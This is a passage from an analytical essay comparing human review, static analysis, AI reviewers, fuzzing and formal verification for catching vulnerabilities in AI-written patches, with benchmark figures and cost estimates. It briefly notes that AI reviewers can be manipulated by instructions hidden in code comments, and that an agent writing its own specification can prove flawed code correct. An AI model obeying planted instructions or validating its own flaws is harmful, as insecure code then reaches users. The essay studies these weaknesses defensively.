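The total varies by a factor of 36, but review costs more than computing in all but one case. At $100 an hour, the costs would be equal only if a reviewer spent about two and a half minutes on each patch. The conclusion that review costs more is therefore much more reliable than the $7,800 figure.

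Half an hour of review seems reasonable for a security-sensitive patch and may be too short, though many ordinary changes need much less. The average reference solution in SusVibes, on which Endor Labs' tasks are based, has 175 lines, so a reviewer would have to read about 350 lines an hour. The reviewer may also need to read other parts of the project. In the Home Assistant task, a reviewer could spot the exposed error log only by knowing that static files bypass the login check. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, and his method misses many such references.

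A more serious weakness of the estimate is its assumption that reading a patch is enough to tell whether it is secure. If reviewers caught flaws at the rates in *Less is More*, 34 to 48 of the 89 vulnerable patches would get through a security-focused review, and 70 to 86 would get through an ordinary one. These numbers are only illustrative, because the flaws in the two studies differ, but they show that a team could pay the whole $7,800 and still accept dozens of vulnerabilities.

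Haynes also argues that better models make review more expensive. This is true of the total cost, because a better model completes more tasks and people have more patches to read. It isn't true of the cost per secure patch, which is

cost of one review / conditional security rate

If each review costs $50, as Haynes assumes, the total cost of reviewing patches from OpenAI's models rose from $6,050 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $7,350 for GPT-6 Astra. But the share of reviewed patches that were secure also rose, from 29.7% to 41.5%, so the cost of finding one secure patch fell from about $168 to $120. It would fall further if a cheaper method could remove vulnerable patches before human review.

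## Can automated review and verification make up the difference?

Automated checks can catch many of the vulnerable patches that agents write, and they cost far less than human review. In a test built from real changes to projects such as Firefox, the best AI reviewers found about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. But no tool with a measured error rate catches enough vulnerabilities for a team to safely merge every patch it passes, and people still have to confirm and fix much of what the tools find.

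### Static analysis

To look for SQL injection, a static analyser needs rules that specify where untrusted data enters the program (a web form, say), which operations are dangerous (a database command), and which functions make data safe. It then searches the code for a path from the form to the command that bypasses the safe functions. The search is quick and covers parts of the program that no test reaches. However, an alarm shows only that the code matches a risky pattern, and the analyser misses flaws that its rules don't cover. For example, no general tool has a rule about which staff may amend a patient's record.

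Yu and colleagues compared static analysis alarms with working exploits. Static analysis flagged 60% of the exploitable solutions that models wrote and 27% of the rest. It did better on the projects' own code, where it flagged only 13% of the fixed versions. These rates probably overstate how well static analysis works, because Yu and colleagues ran only the rules for the weakness each task was known to involve. A team that doesn't know what to look for has to run many more rules and will get more false alarms.

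An alarm is also less likely to be right when vulnerabilities are rarer. In that experiment 87% of the alarms were on exploitable code, but three-quarters of all the solutions were exploitable. If only 10 of a team's 100 patches were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, the analyser would flag 6 of those 10 and about 24 of the other 90, so only about one alarm in five would be right.

### AI reviewers on real vulnerabilities

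An AI reviewer is an agent that reads a proposed change, usually with access to the rest of the project, and comments on possible problems. It doesn't need a hand-written rule for each type of flaw, and it can infer a project's own rules from the surrounding code. However, its comments are unproven claims, and a lack of comments doesn't show that the change is free of flaws.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as reviewers on SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 code changes that introduced a vulnerability or, in seven cases, failed to remove one. The changes come from nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, the encryption library OpenSSL, and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Earlier benchmarks mostly created vulnerable changes by undoing a later fix, which centres the change on the lines relevant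 to the vulnerability. SecPRBench uses the developers' original changes, including unrelated edits. The reviewer can see the change, its commit message and the project's files, but cannot access the project's history or the web.

A reviewer gets credit only for explaining the cause of the vulnerability. One task uses a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The change altered the kind of table number that Wasmtime requires, but one caller kept passing the old kind. A comment counts as a detection if it connects this mismatch to the use of the wrong table, but not if it only gives a general warning to check the bounds at the same place.

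| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found (%) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.7 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant, but progress between generations is clearer. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

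In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. One nine-line change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left part of a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. All eight reviewers reported a problem in that file, but four reported that the program failed to free the memory, and the three GPT models described a logic error. A developer who follows such a comment to the right lines may still find the flaw, but an agent that fixes only the reported problem would leave it in place.

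On average, the reviewers found nearly three-quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. The lower rate for logic errors is a concern because coding agents often omit permission checks, and a missing check is a logic error. However, SecPRBench covers systems software, so it provides little direct evidence about permission rules in web applications.

### How often AI reviewers raise false alarms

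SecPRBench includes a repaired version of each change. The judge never found that a reviewer had reported the removed flaw as still present, but in about three-quarters of the reviews of repaired versions, the reviewer reported some problem in a file where the flaw had been. A team that blocked every change with such a comment would therefore block most of the repaired changes too. A repaired change may contain other flaws, so Yang and colleagues do not count every comment on it as false, and SecPRBench does not give a false-alarm rate.

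Reviewers can also correctly block a change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that the reviewers it tested often blocked a malicious pull request without identifying its flaw.

More thorough review can find more vulnerabilities, but it also gives people more to read. Claude Opus 5.5 found 7.7 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Defending Code security harness than with an ordinary harness, at about ten times the median cost. It found all ten flaws in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, while no reviewer with an ordinary harness found more than six. It also found six flaws that all eight ordinary reviewers missed, but the six reports containing them each listed more than a dozen findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, reported less and found 8.3 points fewer of the vulnerabilities with OpenAI's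 Codex Security plugin, at about five times the cost.

AI reviewers did worse in a test on mostly ordinary bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, and asked reviewers to examine that pull request. The best systems, which used the older models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the 174 known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although language models acting as judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team could therefore be pleased with the comments of a reviewer that misses most of the serious bugs. The two benchmarks differ in models, languages and scoring, so the gap between one-third and three-quarters does not show that vulnerabilities are easier to spot than other bugs.

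### Attack by a second agent

A second agent can also test a patch by attacking it. It reads the change, guesses what might be wrong, writes an exploit and runs it against an isolated copy of the program. A separate check then looks for a forbidden effect, such as a new file on the server or another user's data in a reply. If that check is sound, a successful attack proves the flaw is real, so false alarms should be rare. The agent can still miss flaws, so a failed attack doesn't show that the patch is secure.

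Agents have become much better at this kind of work. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. However, Yang and colleagues point out that CyberGym starts from a known vulnerability and gives the agent hints that vary with the difficulty level. Its scores are therefore closer to how often an agent can demonstrate a flaw it has been pointed to than to how often it would notice one in an unfamiliar patch.

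Some real flaws are also hard to demonstrate. When Yang and colleagues built SecPRBench, they already knew about every vulnerability and often had a public exploit to adapt. Automatic checks, mostly replayed attacks, still confirmed only 217 of the 265 cases. People had to judge the other 48, some of which depended on the exact timing of events, while others would not run properly on old versions of the software. A team that ignored every warning without a working exploit would therefore have few false alarms but would dismiss some real vulnerabilities.

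### Fuzzing

Fuzzing replaces the attacker's reasoning with a very large number of attempts. A typical modern fuzzer works like this:

1. It runs the program on a sample input and records which parts of the code run.
2. It makes a small change to the input, such as flipping a few bits, and runs the program again.
3. If the changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
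4. It saves any input that makes the program crash or hang.

Developers usually add checks called sanitizers, which stop the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Each reported crash comes with an input that reproduces it, so false alarms are rare, though not every crash is useful to an attacker.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If one random input in a million triggers a flaw, a thousand ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second makes 3.6 million attempts in an hour, and its chance of triggering the flaw at least once is

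1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

But if the flaw appears only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, and random attempts would not find it in a lifetime. Keeping the inputs that reach new code helps when the program checks the value piece by piece.

A fuzzer can only report effects that it is set up to detect. The missing permission check in OpenEMR causes no crash, and neither does the Django function that reveals usernames through its response times. Even if a fuzzer happened to produce a malicious settings archive for the importer that Kimi K3 wrote, it would need a special check to detect that the server had created a forbidden object. Fuzzing works best on memory errors, the family of weaknesses that agents in the experiments by Wu and colleagues already avoided most often.

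The security benchmarks give no detection rate for fuzzing to compare with the 60% for static analysis. SecRepoBench and SecureVibeBench only replay inputs that a fuzzer has already found. To measure that rate, researchers would have to fuzz each new patch from the start, with a fixed time limit, and count how many of the known vulnerabilities the fuzzer rediscovers.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can establish what no number of tests can, that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Someone first writes the property in a precise logical language. For the medical-records task, it might be:

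for every user u and record r, if the program changes r at u's request, then u has permission to amend r

A verification tool turns the code and a property it should satisfy into logical statements, then tries to prove that the code can never violate that property. For difficult programs, a person or an agent has to supply the steps of the proof, and a small, trusted program checks each one. This suits code written by agents, because the checker rejects any wrong step, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

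A proof covers only the properties in the specification. Suppose an agent proves that Django's `verify_password` accepts a password if and only if it matches the stored one. The insecure version in SusVibes satisfies that property, since all its refusals are correct. The proof would not rule out the timing attack, because the property does not cover how long a refusal takes. Similarly, a proof that syft prints exactly the fields labelled for printing does not show that the password field should have that label.

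The specification is therefore a weak point, especially if the agent writes both it and the code. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, warn that tests written by a model may reproduce what the code does instead of checking what it should do. An agent that derives a specification from its own code could make the same mistake and prove that a flawed program behaves exactly as written. Many of the flaws that agents introduce break rules that nobody stated, and a proof cannot enforce a rule missing from the specification. A proof also holds only if the parts outside it, such as libraries and the operating system, behave as described.

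A sound verification tool never accepts code that violates the stated property, but it can fail to find a proof for correct code. How secure verified code would be in practice is harder to say. None of the main security benchmarks, including SusVibes, BaxBench, CASE-Bench and the Last Secure Code Benchmark, requires agents to write proofs. A useful experiment would have agents write specifications and verified code for these benchmarks' tasks, then run the hidden attacks against that code. Any successful attack would reveal a property that the agent had left out of its specification.

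### What is left after a check

Error rates are easier to interpret when applied to a set of patches. In the results that Haynes analyses, Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, of which 89 were vulnerable and 67 secure. Suppose a checker catches 60% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 27% of the secure ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 53 | 36 | 89 |
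| Secure | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Total | 71 | 85 | 156 |

A team that merged all 85 patches the checker passes would still accept 36 vulnerable ones, or 42%, compared with 57% without the checker. The 60% and 27% come from Yu and colleagues' test of static analysis on CASE-Bench, a different benchmark with different models, so the example shows how error rates combine but does not predict the result for these patches.

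In general, if a share v of the patches is vulnerable, and the checker flags a share d of the vulnerable ones and a share f of the secure ones, the vulnerable share of what remains is

v(1 − d) / [v(1 − d) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

The next table applies this to the 156 patches with three detection rates. The second is that of the best AI reviewer in SecPRBench, and the third is the share of vulnerabilities that at least one of the eight reviewers found. Their false-alarm rates are unknown, so the table shows three possibilities:

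| Vulnerable patches flagged | Vulnerable share of the rest if 0% of secure patches are flagged | If 27% are flagged | If 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 42% | 52% |
| 78.1% | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| 91.3% | 10% | 14% | 19% |

False alarms remove secure patches, which raises the share of vulnerable ones among the patches a checker accepts. With a false-alarm rate of 27%, the checker would have to catch 97% of the vulnerable patches to bring that share below 5%.

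An imperfect check can still be worth paying for. At the average cost in SecPRBench, reviewing all 156 patches once would take about $69 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $499 with Grok 4.6, compared with Haynes's estimate of $7,800 for human review. The team could send flagged patches back to the agent and save human review for the rest.

### A different model as reviewer

Using one model to check another's code makes sense if the two make different mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, at least one of six models wrote working and secure code for 44.0% of the Last Secure Code Benchmark's tasks, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. The two best models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, together did so for 162 of the 450 tasks (36%), and the other four added only 36 more. Wu and colleagues conclude that a second model reviewing the first would cover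 more than any single agent.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the six models only wrote code and did not review it. A model may write secure code by habit without being able to explain what is wrong with someone else's. Reaching 44.0% would also require somebody to pick the secure solution out of six, which is the problem review is supposed to solve. Part of the gain may also come from the number of attempts rather than the variety of models, since six attempts by the same model might have secured more tasks than one attempt.

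The models' failures also overlap a great deal. If each model had succeeded or failed independently, about 76% of the tasks would have been secured by at least one model.

SecPRBench gives more direct evidence because its models did act as reviewers. The three leading agents together found about nine in ten vulnerabilities, well above the 78.1% that the best one found alone. Adding more reviewers helped little, and all eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four. They all missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been

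265 × 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.05

A second or third reviewer from a different developer is useful, but even in a large panel, all the reviewers miss some of the same problems. The pooled figure also does not account for the effort of reading every reviewer's false alarms.

SecPRBench does not show whether a different model is a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code, because developers wrote its vulnerable changes long ago. When Sun and colleagues asked agents whether vulnerable code the agents had written contained bugs, they identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, so a model can usefully review its own code. A direct test would have several models review their own and one another's patches and compare the flaws found and the false alarms.

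### The case for ending routine human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. He lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He thinks agents can serve all four more cheaply than developers, who spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review at large organisations. Agents can check every commit, run the tests and propose a repair.

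He also argues that having agents write code and people approve it will not work, because people cannot keep up with the volume and tend to approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. He would instead have an independent agent review most changes. People would handle changes the agents are unsure about, high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

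Monperrus's criticism of human review has support. Reviewers often approve agents' changes without comment, and in *Less is More* between 46% and 62% of developers found each planted flaw, even when told to look for security problems. The best AI reviewers found 78% of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench, though the flaws and the code were different. But weak human review does not make review by agents good enough. Monperrus offers no new experiment, and much of his evidence for agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, whose functional tests provide little evidence of whether agents can spot a missing permission check.

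Monperrus would let agents approve most incremental features and bug fixes, but this depends on being able to tell which changes are risky. Many serious vulnerabilities come from requests that look routine, such as requests to build a page that shows an error log or write code that reads the size of an image. A rule that sends only obvious security work to human reviewers would miss them.

Monperrus acknowledges that agents may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and he suggests using specialised security models and requiring several independent agents to agree. That would help only up to a point, because all eight reviewers missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. Unlike human reviewers, agents can also be manipulated by instructions that an attacker hides in a comment or other text in the code, and Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists.

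Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied what happens when AI reviewers work alone. They compared agents' pull requests from the AIDev dataset that had comments but no formal approval or rejection:

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

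Chowdhury and Ferdous then looked at the 98 pull requests in the top row that were closed without merging. In 60.2% of these, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a significant problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. They conclude that AI reviewers should support people rather than replace them.

The results fit that advice but are weak evidence for it. People may have chosen to comment on the pull requests they already wanted to merge and left the others to the bots. A lower merge rate is not necessarily bad, since a good reviewer stops bad patches. Chowdhury and Ferdous did not measure comments on merged pull requests, so they cannot show that noisy comments led to rejection. They identified important comments partly by keywords, which can miss useful comments worded differently. The study also does not isolate reviewers based on language models, because 36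 of the 98 pull requests had comments from GitHub's security scanning bot, which reports results from static analysis and other checks.

Chowdhury and Ferdous quote an industry report that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. Their study undermines the optimistic inference that the AI reviewers have found what people would have found. The figure shows only that people have stopped commenting, and neither it nor the merge rates measure how many vulnerabilities got through. To test Monperrus's proposal, a company could randomly assign changes to human review, agent review or both, plant the same known flaws in each group, and count how many reach the final code.

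### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

A checker improves security only if someone acts on its findings. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows how a backlog can form. It uses the company's models to look for vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a report for Infosecurity Magazine, gives the state of the ledger on 2 November:

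| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

These counts come from an analysis by VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws since September, while the number marked fixed had risen by only 15.

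The figure of 217 understates how many findings maintainers have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings that projects have published fixes for, whether or not their maintainers replied to the reports. That is still only about 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so some fixes may not have been ready.

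Human review is also a bottleneck before reports go out. According to Anthropic, its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by early October, and people had checked roughly 6,000 of them. By then the company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the projects to check them.

The quality of the reports is disputed. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but Cornelißen notes that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Six others were confirmed but of low severity. Both figures could be right, because a heavily studied project like curl has fewer obvious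 flaws left to find, so a larger share of the reports about it may be wrong.

Checking findings before reporting them can keep the backlog smaller. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service, which he says confirms each finding and produces reproducible evidence before contacting the maintainers. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and 80% now have a fix. He has an interest in making his service look good, and its smaller scale may explain part of the difference.

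Glasswing looks for flaws in software that people already use, where maintainers have to investigate each report and release a new version. Flaws in a new patch are easier to handle, because the agent that wrote it can revise it at once and the project can refuse to merge it until the checks pass. But someone still has to settle disagreements between the agent and the reviewer, and a reviewer that raises many false alarms can create a backlog there too.
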